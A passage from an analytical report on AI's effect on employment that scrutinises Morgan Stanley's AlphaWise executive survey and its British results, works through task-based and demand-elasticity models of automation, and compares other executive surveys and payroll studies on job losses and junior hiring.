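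Several other explanations for Britain's result fit less well. *UK Job Cuts Signals AI Productivity Outpacing Workforce Transitions*, published by the CHRO Association, an organisation for heads of human resources, mentions high labour costs, slow growth and Britain's many administrative and professional jobs. It argues that employers in expensive countries have more reason to replace workers quickly. But British companies in Wave 1 eliminated or left unfilled 23% of jobs, a slightly smaller share than German, Japanese and Australian companies. Britain's large professional services industry can't explain the result either, because Wave 1 didn't include it. British retailers and carmakers may still employ more office staff than foreign ones.

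Morgan Stanley's European strategists suggest instead that AI is spreading faster in Britain and that companies there focus more on productivity. Pound Sterling Live links this view to Wave 2, in which British companies reported the largest productivity gain of any country. In Wave 1, however, they reported a gain no higher than average and still had the largest job loss. If faster adoption were the main reason, Britain would probably have led on productivity in both waves.

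A survey of British companies that don't use AI would help to show whether AI caused the job cuts, because those companies paid the same taxes and wages. AI would be the likelier cause if they had kept hiring, but the tax and the weak economy would be likelier if they had stopped too. Pound Sterling Live reports that British vacancies had fallen by 65,000 in a year to 711,000, the lowest since 2021. This figure covers employers with and without AI, so the weakness in hiring extended well beyond the companies that AlphaWise surveyed, but it doesn't show how much of the weakness AI caused.

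### How precise the figures are

The bank's public documents don't give the full questionnaire, the response rate, the margins of error or the number of companies in each country and sector. Without these, readers can't calculate the uncertainty in a result such as Britain's 8%.

If AlphaWise divided its 935 Wave 1 interviews equally among five countries, it spoke to about 187 companies in each. The uncertainty also depends on how much companies differ. Suppose that the standard deviation of their net job change was 20 percentage points, which would typically put about two thirds of companies within 20 points of the average. This is a guess, but a plausible one given that the averages for different company sizes ranged from +4% to −15%. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would then be

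1.96 × 20 / √187 ≈ 2.9 percentage points.

Britain's net loss could then be anywhere from about 5% to 11%. The same assumptions give these margins for other groups:

| Wave 1 result | Companies | Illustrative margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Average for all companies | 935 | ±1.3 points |
| Average for one country | 187 | ±2.9 points |
| Difference between two countries | 187 in each | ±4.1 points |
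| Car companies in Britain and Germany | 75 | ±4.5 points |
| One sector in one country | 37 | ±6.4 points |

On these assumptions, the overall net loss and the 10-point gap between Britain and the United States are both large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain them. Britain's 4-point gap with Germany is borderline. Its 1-point gap with Japan is well within the margin of error, as is the 1-point difference between the two waves. If companies varied more than assumed, the margins would grow in proportion. For example, a standard deviation of 30 points would raise the margin for one country to 4.3 points.

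The productivity figures may be less precise than they look. Morgan Stanley published the Wave 1 answers in three ranges: 1% to 10%, 11% to 20% and more than 20%. If the executives chose from these ranges instead of entering exact numbers, the average depends on the value the bank assigned to each range. Using the midpoints of the two lower ranges and 25% for the highest gives an average of about 11%, while using 40% for the highest gives more than 13%. The published 11.5% is therefore credible as a rough estimate, but the half point may mean very little.

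A margin of error also covers only random variation in who is sampled. Interviewing ten times as many executives would make it much smaller, but would not correct the results if companies with dramatic stories were more willing to take part, or if executives generally gave AI too much credit. These problems could easily be larger than the sampling error, and nobody can estimate them without knowing how AlphaWise recruited its respondents and how many declined.

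### The bank's interests and its replies

Morgan Stanley makes money from many of the companies its analysts write about. Byrd and colleagues disclose that the bank rated the shares of 3,695 companies in January 2026, and that 890 of them, about a quarter, had paid it for investment banking in the previous twelve months. The bank pays its analysts partly based on its revenues, including revenue from investment banking, though it says their pay does not depend on particular deals. Byrd and colleagues also recommend shares based on how much companies stand to gain from AI, and evidence that AI already saves companies money makes those recommendations more persuasive.

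The bank's earlier analysis had led it to expect that AI would increase employment, and the survey pointed the other way, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the bank wanted to find job losses. Commercial interest is more likely to have influenced which industries it surveyed and which results it put in the headline. A net loss of 4% attracts more attention than the finding that new hires outnumbered eliminated positions.

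The bank has acknowledged some of these weaknesses. Fletcher and Byrd were both cautious about how much of the change in jobs to attribute to AI. In May, the bank's chief economist, Seth Carpenter, said on its podcast *Thoughts on the Market* that the early evidence on AI and jobs was reassuring, but "the story is still being written".

Byrd and Fletcher answered doubts about the sample by describing the result as close to a worst case. Their argument holds only if the industries where AI helps companies most also lose the most jobs to it. Morgan Stanley measured the expected benefit of AI against companies' earnings, and better stock control or fewer delivery errors can save a company a lot of money with few job losses. An industry with less to gain could still lose more jobs if most of its employees do work that AI can take over. The bank would need results from such industries, and from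 companies that use little AI, to show that its sample was close to a worst case.

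## Why higher productivity can cut jobs or add them

A company's workforce equals its output divided by its output per worker. This is true by definition, so it can't explain why a company cut jobs. But it does mean that if each worker produces more, the company has to sell more, employ fewer people, or do both.

Wave 1 executives put their productivity gain at 11.5% on average. With flat output, a company would then need only

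1 ÷ 1.115 ≈ 0.897

of its previous workforce, or 10.3% fewer workers. The reported net loss was only 4%, which fits the output growth of about 7% calculated earlier. The same calculation gives output growth of about 13% for the American companies and only 1% to 2% for the British ones, although executives in both countries reported nearly the same productivity gain. On these figures, American and British companies differed mainly in how much more they sold.

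This analysis treats the executives' estimates as gains in output per worker, but they may overstate those gains. An executive whose staff now write reports 11.5% faster might well give 11.5% as the productivity gain, even if writing reports takes up only a third of the staff's time. Output per worker would then have risen by less than 4%, and a workforce 4% smaller would produce about as much as before.

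### When customers buy more

Whether a company can sell the extra output depends largely on its customers. Economists describe their response with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Suppose that output per worker rises by a factor *g* and that the price falls in proportion. With an elasticity of *ε*, sales grow by a factor of *g* to the power *ε*. Since each worker now produces *g* times as much, employment changes by the factor

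*g*^(*ε* − 1).

For a productivity gain of 11.5%, *g* is 1.115 and the price falls by 10.3%. The results for three elasticities are:

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5.6% | −5.3% |
| 1 | +11.5% | 0% |
| 1.5 | +17.7% | +5.6% |

Bookkeeping might have an elasticity of 0.5. A small shop needs one set of accounts a year and won't order a second just because the price has dropped, though it may buy a little more advice. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total amount as before and get more for it, so the industry needs the same number of workers. An elasticity of 1.5 is more likely for something that many people want but few can afford, such as custom software for small businesses. As the price falls, total spending rises and the industry hires more workers.

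With an elasticity of demand of about 0.6, an 11.5% productivity gain would lead to a 4% job loss. The surveyed companies' sales also depended on interest rates, taxes and the state of the economy, so these figures don't show that demand at these companies had that elasticity.

The elasticity can also change as an industry matures. In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), the economist James Bessen used two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars, and found that automation at first increased employment in these industries because demand was highly elastic. Later, productivity kept rising but jobs declined. In textiles, this could happen because people with few clothes buy much more when cloth gets cheaper, but stop doing so once their wardrobes are full. By this reasoning, AI could add jobs in one industry and remove them in another even if it raised productivity equally in both.

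The formula also assumes that the price falls as much as output per worker rises. This is a strong assumption because wages are only part of most companies' costs. If they make up 40% and other costs per unit stay the same, a productivity gain of 11.5% lowers the cost of each unit by only about 4%. If the price falls by the same amount, employment would drop by 4.5% even with an elasticity of 1.5. Keeping the number of jobs constant would require an elasticity of about 2.6.

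A company may also keep the gain as profit. Its price and sales then stay the same, and it needs 10.3% fewer workers whatever the elasticity. Morgan Stanley expected investors in 2026 to worry less about pressure on prices and more about how well companies turned efficiency gains from AI into financial results. If investors reward higher margins over lower prices, job cuts become more likely, at least in the short run.

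### Displaced workers and new tasks

AI often takes over some tasks completely and leaves others untouched, whereas the calculations so far have assumed that it makes every worker a little faster. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe production as a set of tasks done by either people or machines. They distinguish three effects of new technology on the demand for workers. Automation moves tasks from people to machines (the displacement effect). It also lowers costs, so companies produce more and need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). New technology can create new tasks that people do better than machines (the reinstatement effect).

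The productivity effect depends on how much money the machines save. In a simple example, a company's 100 workers share ten equal tasks, wages are the only cost, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5. Software then takes over one task and displaces ten workers. If the software costs 95% as much as they did, total costs fall by only 0.5%, sales barely grow, and the company ends up with about 91 workers. If it costs 10% as much, total costs fall by 9%, sales rise by about 15%, and the company needs 104 workers. Software that saves little is therefore worse for employment here than software that saves a lot, because it replaces the same number of workers without making the product much cheaper.

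The survey's counts fit this model only loosely. Eliminated jobs are closest to displacement, which probably also explains some of the jobs that companies did not backfill. Retraining moves people to tasks that people still do, which helps them but doesn't by itself create work. New hires could reflect either of the effects that add jobs. A clinic might hire a nurse because scheduling software lets it treat more patients, or it might hire someone to correct the software's mistakes. The survey counts both as new hires, although only the second involves a new task.

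In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, new tasks always raise both the demand for labour and the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to workers. The productivity effect can raise employment even as the labour share falls. Using industry data, they attributed the slower growth of American employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement of workers by automation, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker reinstatement of workers through new tasks and slower productivity growth.

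New kinds of work have usually taken years to become a large part of employment. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) uses data that the economist David Autor and colleagues compiled from job titles in the American census. Titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of work in 1990, those added during the 1990s for 11.4% in 2000, and those added since 2000 for 9.9% in 2018. At that pace, most new hires in Wave 1 probably went into existing occupations.

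The historical figures are uncertain. An earlier count by the economist Jeffrey Lin used a different list of titles as the starting point for each decade. It found that new work fell from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000, while the later count found that new work tripled over the decade. Under either measure, new tasks could arrive too slowly to help someone who loses a job this year, and *AI and the Two Margins of Work* warns that past adjustments could take a generation.

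### Growth at a competitor's expense

Demand for one company's product usually responds more to price than demand for the whole industry's product does. If a single insurer lowers its premiums, it can win customers from other insurers, but if all insurers lower theirs, people won't buy many more policies. A company that automates can therefore hire while its industry cuts jobs.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, found this pattern in France. They followed 55,390 manufacturing companies from 2010 to 2015 and used customs records, tax files, suppliers' client lists and a government survey to find the 598 that had bought industrial robots. These were 1% of the companies but employed about 20% of the workers. After adjustment for initial size and productivity, hours worked at the robot buyers rose by 10.9% relative to other companies in the same industry and area,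 so a survey of robot buyers alone would have suggested that robots add jobs.

Employment at a typical company fell by 2.5% when competitors accounting for another 10% of competing sales adopted robots. To estimate the total effect, Acemoglu and colleagues gave larger companies more weight and allowed for adoption by competitors, which reduced the employment gain at companies that bought robots to 3.5%. Those companies employed a fifth of the workforce, so their gain raised industry employment by only 0.7%. Losses at competitors lowered it by 3.9%, for a net loss of 3.2%.

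The size of this loss is uncertain. The estimate falls to 1.2% when the comparison uses broader industry groups. Simple comparisons between industries with more and fewer robots give losses of roughly 1.4% to 2.9%, but none of these estimates is precise enough to rule out zero at the usual 95% level. The companies that bought robots might also have outgrown their competitors without them, since companies with good prospects are more likely to invest. Still, the competitors' losses are good evidence that some of the robot buyers' growth came at their expense.

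The study's appendix gives the exact condition under which an adopter gains jobs relative to its competitors while the industry loses them:

1 ÷ [(*σ* − 1)(1 − *θ*)] < *π* < 1 ÷ [(1 + *κ*)(1 − *θ*)]

Here *π* is the natural logarithm of the cost of doing a task with a worker divided by the cost of doing it with a machine. *θ* is the share of tasks that machines already do, *σ* measures how readily customers switch between companies, and *κ* measures how readily the supply of machines grows when their price rises. For example, when *θ* = 0.4, *σ* = 5 and *κ* = 1, if workers cost less than about 1.5 times as much as machines, automation saves too little for the adopter to gain on its competitors, and the industry loses jobs as well. If workers cost more than about 2.3 times as much, the savings are large enough for the whole industry to hire. Between these values, adopters gain on their competitors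 while total employment falls.

Unlike the French robot buyers, the AI adopters in Morgan Stanley's survey reported a net job loss. But if their output grew by 7%, they may have taken some of those sales from competitors, whose job losses the survey would miss. In an industry where AI adopters and other companies each have half of the sales and half of the workers, a 7% increase in the adopters' sales would mean a 7% decrease at the others if total sales were flat. If the others' productivity didn't change, they would cut 7% of their jobs, and the industry would lose 5.5% of its jobs, more than the 4% lost at the adopters. If total sales grew enough to absorb the adopters' extra output, the others would lose no jobs and the industry would lose only 2%.

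Jobs can also appear in other industries. A household that pays less for car insurance may spend the difference in restaurants, and a company that replaces staff with AI pays someone to build and run the data centres. The French estimate leaves out such effects, as Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge, so a loss of 3.2% in manufacturing doesn't mean that France as a whole lost those jobs. New companies may also create jobs that the AlphaWise survey missed, since a company founded nine months ago, for example, could not take part.

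Job cuts can also spread by reducing consumer spending. In the theoretical model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), each company saves the full wage of every worker it replaces but bears only a tiny part of the resulting fall in spending. A retailer that dismisses 100 people loses few sales when they shop less, but if all employers do the same, they all lose customers and have another reason to cut. In the model, the labour share (the portion of income that goes to workers) doesn't fall if new tasks absorb workers faster than AI displaces them. If displacement outpaces both new tasks and the economy's self-correcting forces, the decline becomes self-reinforcing.

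### If AI can do the new tasks too

Reinstatement works only if people are better suited than machines to the new tasks. Lichtenberg's objection to the spreadsheet comparison applies here because an AI system capable of judgement might take over a new task soon after it appears.

Recent models give different results for wages partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI replaces workers, complements them or creates new tasks for them. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), wages fall if AI is a perfect substitute for workers, because displacement outweighs the productivity effect. If AI and workers complement each other, as in the paper's main scenario, wages rise, though the labour share still falls. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) varies the supply of new tasks instead. The labour share settles at about 40% if automation creates no new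 tasks for people and at about 60% if new tasks balance the automated ones.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) takes the idea to its limit by assuming that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power will grow without bound. Under these assumptions, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science. People may keep some other work, perhaps in hospitality or live entertainment, because computing power is more useful elsewhere. Pascual Restrepo also worked on the task model and the French study, and he now sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

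Computing costs then limit what people can earn. If AI can do a year of a bookkeeper's work with £20,000 of computing power, no employer will pay a bookkeeper more than that for long. The economy grows as computing power grows, but wages don't keep up, and the share of income that goes to workers eventually approaches zero.

Even so, Restrepo argues that total wages never fall below their level before AI, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they produced before. If their work were worth less than that in the AI economy, moving them into the zone would increase total output, and in a competitive economy such an opportunity would not last. The argument applies only to workers as a group, so bookkeepers could still lose while nurses gain. It also fails if the zone needs land or energy that businesses using AI can outbid it for, although Restrepo expects AI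 to increase the supply of these too.

The transition to this state could be gradual or sudden. If computing power is scarce, companies automate each task gradually as it becomes affordable, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful and companies are waiting for better AI, they automate a task as soon as the technology works. Workers then take a sudden pay cut if it was their last remaining task. Everyone in Restrepo's model still finds work at some wage, so the harm is lower pay, which Morgan Stanley's net job change doesn't measure.

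## What other surveys of executives found

Other surveys of executives have found far smaller job losses from AI than Morgan Stanley's did. When asked about the past, most executives in these surveys said AI had not changed the size of their workforce.

Yotzov and colleagues ran one of the largest surveys of executives. Between November 2025 and January 2026, starting a few weeks after AlphaWise's Wave 1 interviews, they put the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives, mostly chief executives and finance chiefs, belonged to four existing business panels, three of them run by central banks. One question was how adopting AI had affected the number of employees in their business over the past three years. The possible answers were "no impact", a rise or fall of up to 5%, and a rise or fall of more than 5%.

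More than 90% chose no impact. Charter, a publication about the workplace, reports that 5% thought AI had reduced headcount, mostly by less than 5%, and 4% thought AI had increased it. (The February version of the study put the "no impact" group at "over 80%", so older accounts may give a lower figure.)

| | No impact on jobs, past three years | Average effect on jobs, past three years | Expected effect, next three years | Morgan Stanley Wave 1, past year |
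|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89% | −0.09% | −1.2% | +2% |
| Britain | 89% | −0.14% | −1.4% | −8% |
| Germany | 95% | +0.07% | −0.1% | −4% |
| Australia | 81% | +0.32% | +0.1% | −4% |
| All companies | over 90% | 0.00% | −0.7% | −4% (including Japan) |

The averages are rough because Yotzov and colleagues counted every small change as 2.5% and every large one as 7.5%, so a company that cut a third of its staff counts as cutting 7.5%. The method can't have missed a large overall loss, though. If 5% of executives reported cuts and most of those cuts were small, fewer than 2.5% reported a large one. Even if all of those companies had cut 30% of their jobs, the overall average would fall by less than 0.6 percentage points.

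Senior financial executives in the United States gave similar answers. Near the end of 2025, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, asked 734 of them by what percentage AI had changed employment at their company that year. The average answer was a 0.01% decrease, both at companies with at least 500 employees and at smaller ones.

### Surveys of AI users

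These surveys include companies that don't use AI, which Morgan Stanley left out, but surveys of AI users alone also find small effects. *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, cites an official British business survey in which 4% of AI-using companies had reduced their headcount. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a nationally representative Census Bureau survey and found that reductions in employment were rare, at 2%. Two thirds of the companies used AI to help people with their tasks.

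The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a regional arm of the American central bank, asks companies in New York and northern New Jersey about AI every August. In 2026, 61% of service companies and 51% of manufacturers had used it in the previous six months, not counting those that used it only to search for information. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026), published on the bank's research blog on 1 September, gives these results for the AI users:

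| Change because of AI, past six months | Service companies | Manufacturers |
|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 4% | none |
| Hired fewer workers than they otherwise would have | about 15% | a handful |
| Hired more workers | about 13% | none |
| Retrained workers | just over a third | more than 20% |

Layoffs at service companies had risen from 1% the year before. The bank's economists also asked what the retraining involved. Most companies were teaching employees to do their existing jobs better, for example by using chatbots, automating routine tasks or checking AI output. Few were preparing people for new roles. If Wave 1 companies gave similar training to the 27% of employees they retrained, much of it was probably unrelated to saving jobs.

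These figures are shares of companies, so a company that laid off one person counts as much as one that laid off a hundred. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, also asked about the size of the change. It surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries in May and June, from chief executives to staff without managerial duties. Among the 1,521 whose organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function, two thirds reported little or no change in total employment because of AI over the past year, 14% reported a decrease and 8% an increase, while 13% didn't know.

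The decreases were mostly modest. About 8% of respondents reported decreases of 3% to 10%, 4% reported 11% to 20%, and 2% reported more than 20%. Taking the midpoints of the first two ranges and 25% for the last gives an average loss of about 1.6% across all the AI users. Counting the increases would make the net loss smaller, although "little or no change" could include some cuts of less than 3%.

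### A balance of minus 5

S&P Global, a financial information company, compiles the Purchasing Managers' Index from regular surveys of businesses around the world. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report that a special edition of the survey found that AI had a net impact on employment of −5 over the past twelve months. Morgan Stanley's Wave 2 also gave a net result of −5, but the two numbers measure different things.

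The −5 from the index survey is the share of companies that increased their workforce because of AI minus the share that decreased it. Suppose 100 companies employ 100 people each. Ten cut jobs because of AI, five add jobs, and 85 make no change, which gives a balance of −5. If each of the 15 companies adds or cuts two jobs, the net loss is ten jobs out of 10,000, or 0.1%. If the ten companies cut one job each and the five add ten each, total employment rises by 0.4%, but the balance is still −5.

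The balance was −6 for British companies, −2 for German ones, +9 for Italian ones and roughly neutral for Japanese ones. Morgan Stanley also found the largest net loss in Britain, but it found a nearly as large loss in Japan. An earlier S&P Global report had described the effect of AI on employment as neutral to slightly positive, so the new balance suggests that cuts have become more common relative to increases.

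### Large companies and clerical work

The surveys' results are closer to Morgan Stanley's on which companies lose jobs. In the index survey, large companies had a balance of −8 for the past year and expected −13 for the next, while small companies expected +3 and medium-sized ones +2. Finance chiefs at large American companies expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% in 2026, while those at smaller companies expected it to increase employment by 0.08%. Yotzov and colleagues found that larger British companies expected AI to have a worse effect on jobs than smaller ones did, even after adjusting for industry, pay, productivity and recent growth.

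These findings fit Wave 1, in which the smallest companies reported a net gain. But the Danish payroll records described earlier suggest the opposite, so the pattern may partly reflect how executives at small companies judge the effect of AI.

Baslandze and colleagues also asked which kinds of work would grow or shrink. The finance chiefs expected routine clerical work, such as data entry and basic accounting, to fall by more than two percentage points as a share of their workforce by 2028, with most of the decline at large companies. They expected skilled technical work, such as engineering and data analysis, to make up part of the difference, mostly at small companies. A clerk who loses a job at a large insurer might therefore find the new openings at a small software company, in jobs that require different skills.

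In open-ended answers, half of the executives wrote that AI would not replace any roles at their company, and 44% described some replacement. Baslandze and colleagues sorted these answers by occupation and divided the number of companies that expected AI to replace the work by the number that expected it to enhance the work. The ratio was about 2 for office and administrative support, the only large group in which replacement was the more common answer. The ratio was 0.8 for business and financial occupations, 0.6 for computing, 0.5 for law and 0.1 for management. A company's expected employment growth in 2026 was 0.43 percentage points lower for each additional occupation in which it expected replacement.

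### What executives expect next

Executives expect larger losses than they have seen so far. In the four-country survey, 18% thought AI would reduce employment at their company by up to 5% over the next three years, and 8% expected a larger reduction. The average forecast was a loss of 0.7%, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. American employees expected a small gain at their own workplaces. In Britain, the expected loss grew from 0.8% in early 2025 to 1.4% by the following winter.

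A small group of British executives who expected job losses thought that about two thirds would come from hiring fewer people and the rest from more employees leaving. The British job losses in Morgan Stanley's survey also came mainly from low hiring.

The American finance chiefs' forecast for 2026 amounts to a loss of about 502,000 jobs, less than 0.4% of the national workforce. This total weights each company by size and industry. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 262,000 to 741,000, so the expected loss is small but probably not zero. About three quarters of the loss is in finance and highly skilled services. The estimates for manufacturing, construction and less skilled services are too imprecise to rule out zero loss.

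Forecasts of AI job cuts have been too high before. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's headcount within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered in both years showed the same pattern, so a change in who took part doesn't explain the gap. In 2026, 39% expected a reduction over the next year, and 43% expected little or no change.

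Executives can predict their future hiring to some extent. Yotzov and colleagues compared British companies' employment forecasts with what happened a year later. A company that had expected 10 percentage points more growth than another typically grew about 4.7 points more. The forecasts usually got the direction right but exaggerated the differences between companies. They covered total employment, and the effect of AI is probably harder to predict.

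In a March follow-up reported in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026) found that American executives expected AI to reduce hiring of workers with college degrees by 0.8% and of those without degrees by 1.1% over the next twelve months. Barrero and colleagues think such estimates lean negative because they leave out jobs at companies that don't exist yet and the extra demand that would follow if AI made people richer.

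### Why Morgan Stanley's losses are larger

Part of the difference comes from averaging a loss among AI users over all companies, as in the earlier example. Official figures on AI use show roughly how large this effect could be. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of American companies using AI in a business function at 18%, or 32% when larger companies count for more. Imagine 1,000 companies with 100,000 employees in total, in which 180 companies use AI and employ 32,000 people. If the AI users lose 4% of their jobs and AI changes nothing elsewhere, the loss is

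32,000 × 4% = 1,280 jobs,

or about 1.3% of the total. An average that counted every company equally would be lower, at 0.7%. If only half of the 32,000 people worked at companies with a year's experience of AI and in the industries that Morgan Stanley chose, the loss would be 640 jobs, or 0.6% of the total.

This dilution certainly happens, but it can't explain the whole difference. If it did, surveys of AI users would find losses like Morgan Stanley's, but McKinsey's respondents reported losses less than half as large. In Britain, an 8% loss at companies like those in Wave 1 could produce a 0.14% loss overall only if those companies employed less than 2% of the workforce or AI had created jobs elsewhere. But 61% of the British companies in the four-country survey's panel were already using some form of AI in early 2025, so by the following winter most users had been using it for nearly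 a year or longer.

Dilution also can't turn a loss into a gain, and in Germany, Australia and the United States the two surveys' results differ in direction as well as size.

The choice of industries seems to explain only a little of this. Baslandze and colleagues found that the expected losses were largest in finance and highly skilled services, which resemble the industries in Wave 2. But in Yotzov and colleagues' British results, no industry had lost more than 0.4% of its jobs to AI in three years. The loss was 0.4% in transport and storage, 0.2% in information and communications and in professional services, 0.1% in wholesale and retail, and close to zero in finance. These groups are broader than Morgan Stanley's, so a heavy loss among carmakers might not show up in the figure for manufacturing as a whole. It is much harder to see how British banks, software companies and professional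 firms could have lost 6% of their jobs in a single year, as Morgan Stanley found in Wave 2, though that wave also covers a few later months.

The time windows make the difference in results harder to explain. Yotzov and colleagues asked about the past three years, which included nearly all of the year that Wave 1 covered, so their survey should have picked up more job losses than Morgan Stanley's question about the past twelve months. Better AI at the time of Morgan Stanley's survey doesn't explain the difference either, because the New York Fed and McKinsey surveys both took place well after Wave 1 and still found few reductions.

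Weighting probably doesn't explain the difference either. In every country except Australia, Yotzov and colleagues gave more weight to companies with more employees. Since large companies tend to report or expect larger losses, this should have made the average loss bigger. Morgan Stanley's weighting is unknown.

Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap. Yotzov and colleagues asked for a single overall effect of AI and offered "no impact" as an answer. Morgan Stanley's result combines separate figures for eliminated jobs, unfilled jobs and new hires. An executive who would choose "no impact" in the first survey may, when asked how many positions the company left unfilled, count every vacancy, including those unrelated to AI. Many companies were shrinking for other reasons. De Lima and colleagues found that 83% of the companies in the S&P Global 1200, a global index of large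 companies, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier, far more than AI alone could plausibly explain.

The number of new hires offers some evidence for this. In Wave 1, new hires equaled 18% of jobs over a year, or about 9% over six months. In the New York Fed's survey, only about 13% of AI-using service companies had hired more people because of AI in six months. To bring the average up to 9%, those companies would each have had to add nearly 70% to their workforce. Companies in the New York region may differ from those AlphaWise surveyed, but they are unlikely to differ by that much. More likely, many Wave 1 executives included hires that had little to do with AI. If they did the same with unfilled jobs, the net loss partly reflects ordinary turnover. This remains a conjecture while the questionnaire is unpublished. Asking the same executives both versions of the question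 would be a good way to test it.

The surveys differ even more on productivity than on jobs. Executives in the four-country survey put AI's effect on sales per employee at 0.29% over three years, while the average in Wave 1 was 11.5%. About 69% of companies in the four-country survey used AI, and 89% had noticed no effect on productivity, so at least 58% of all companies, or about five in six AI users, used AI without noticing an effect. In Wave 1, almost every company reported a gain. Either AlphaWise reached a very different kind of AI user, or its respondents meant something different by productivity.

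Both are plausible. AlphaWise interviewed executives who knew their company's AI strategy in detail, and a company that has such an executive is probably more committed to AI than one whose staff occasionally use a chatbot. Among AI-using service companies in the New York Fed's survey, the median share of workers who used it was 17%. As for the meaning of productivity, Baslandze and colleagues compared finance chiefs' direct estimates for 2025 with the gain implied by their answers about revenue and employment. The direct estimates were around three times the implied gain of 0.6%. The researchers think much of this gap reflects benefits that have not yet shown up in revenue. Asking executives directly produces a larger number, but a factor of three is far too small to explain the difference between 0.29% and 11.5%.

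Recruitment could also matter. The American and British panels that Yotzov and colleagues used recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and do not pay them. The researchers cite evidence that as many as 80% of respondents in paid online surveys of hard-to-reach groups can be impostors. AlphaWise also interviewed online, but there is no evidence that it had this problem.

The surveys' results most likely differ because Morgan Stanley surveyed unusually committed AI users and because its questions led respondents to count some job changes that had other causes. The available evidence isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

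### Whether heavier users cut more jobs

If commitment to AI matters, companies that use it more should report larger cuts. The Census survey comes closest to testing this. Bonney and colleagues found that companies were more likely to report a decline in employment when they used AI in their business functions and had made operational investments in it. After accounting for these two factors, they found no such link for workers' use of AI for their own tasks.

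The distinction makes sense. An accountant who asks a chatbot to draft emails may finish earlier, but the company still needs the accountant. If the company buys a system that receives, checks and pays invoices, it may no longer need some of the people who did that work. Counting how many employees use AI wouldn't show this difference.

Baslandze and colleagues found a similar pattern in the mix of jobs. Companies that invested more in AI were more likely to reduce the share of their staff in routine clerical work. They also tended to expand skilled technical work, though the link with the amount invested was weaker. This is evidence that heavier investment goes with a change in the kinds of jobs at a company, but not necessarily with fewer jobs overall.

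Heavy users are a small group, so even large cuts among them could be hard to see in an average. Barrero and colleagues found that more than half of American companies expected to spend at most $200 per employee on AI in 2026, while the top tenth planned to spend at least $2,800. Companies in professional and business services expected to spend $3,470 per employee, compared with almost $900 in manufacturing. They also expected AI to reduce their hiring of workers without degrees by 1.8%, compared with an average of 1.1% for all industries. This is weaker evidence than the Census result because it compares industries and relies on expectations.

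None of these findings proves that heavier AI use caused the cuts. A company that already plans to close its invoicing department has good reason to invest in AI software that can do the work, and would then show up in the data as a heavy user with a shrinking workforce. Struggling companies might also turn to AI to save money, although Bonney and colleagues found that companies using AI more broadly tended to perform better.

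## What payroll records and official statistics show

Payroll records and job histories show whom companies employed, regardless of what executives think of AI. They don't show why a company hired or didn't hire, so economists compare AI adopters with similar companies, or occupations that AI can affect with occupations it mostly can't. Most of these comparisons find fewer openings for beginners. The executives Morgan Stanley surveyed reported net job cuts on average, but the comparisons have mixed results on whether companies that adopt AI end up with fewer employees in total.

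### Adopters with more senior staff

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand*, found signs of modest growth at companies that adopted AI. The two economists, at Stanford University and King's College London, analysed 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. According to Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), senior employment at the adopters rose by 6.7% over five years, junior employment fell by 3%, and the junior share of the workforce fell by 1.9 percentage points. Those five years are the whole period the data cover, January 2021 to March 2026, and few companies can have used generative AI for that long.

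Chandar and Klein Teeselink inferred which companies had adopted AI from advertisements for jobs that involve using it. A growing company posts more advertisements, so it is more likely to post one that mentions AI. Simply comparing adopters with other companies could therefore make growth that was already under way look like an effect of AI.

To get around this, the economists looked at the foreign affiliates of adopting companies. Suppose a German insurer adopts AI and its Brazilian subsidiary follows. The decision came from headquarters, so it probably had little to do with how business was going in Brazil. They followed such affiliates over time and compared them with similar affiliates of other companies. The comparison works if the parent's adoption changes the affiliate's staffing only through AI, which would not be the case if parents that adopt AI also tend to have more money to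 expand abroad.

The published percentages are consistent if about 28 of every 100 employees were junior. A 3% fall in junior employment would leave 27.2 junior employees, and a 6.7% rise in senior employment would increase the other 72 to 76.8. The junior share would fall from 28% to about 26.1%. Total employment would rise 4%, whereas Morgan Stanley found a 4% net loss in Wave 1. Senior growth would account for about two thirds of the fall in the junior share. This matches the paper's explanation that the share fell mainly because senior employment grew.

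Revelio Labs, a workforce analytics company, similarly reports in its *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) that companies that adopted AI were still expanding, mostly in senior roles, while employment grew more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI. Revelio Labs thinks both can be true because employers without AI may already be hiring less in anticipation of what it will soon do. If so, comparing adopters with other companies understates the jobs lost to AI, because the other companies have lost some too.

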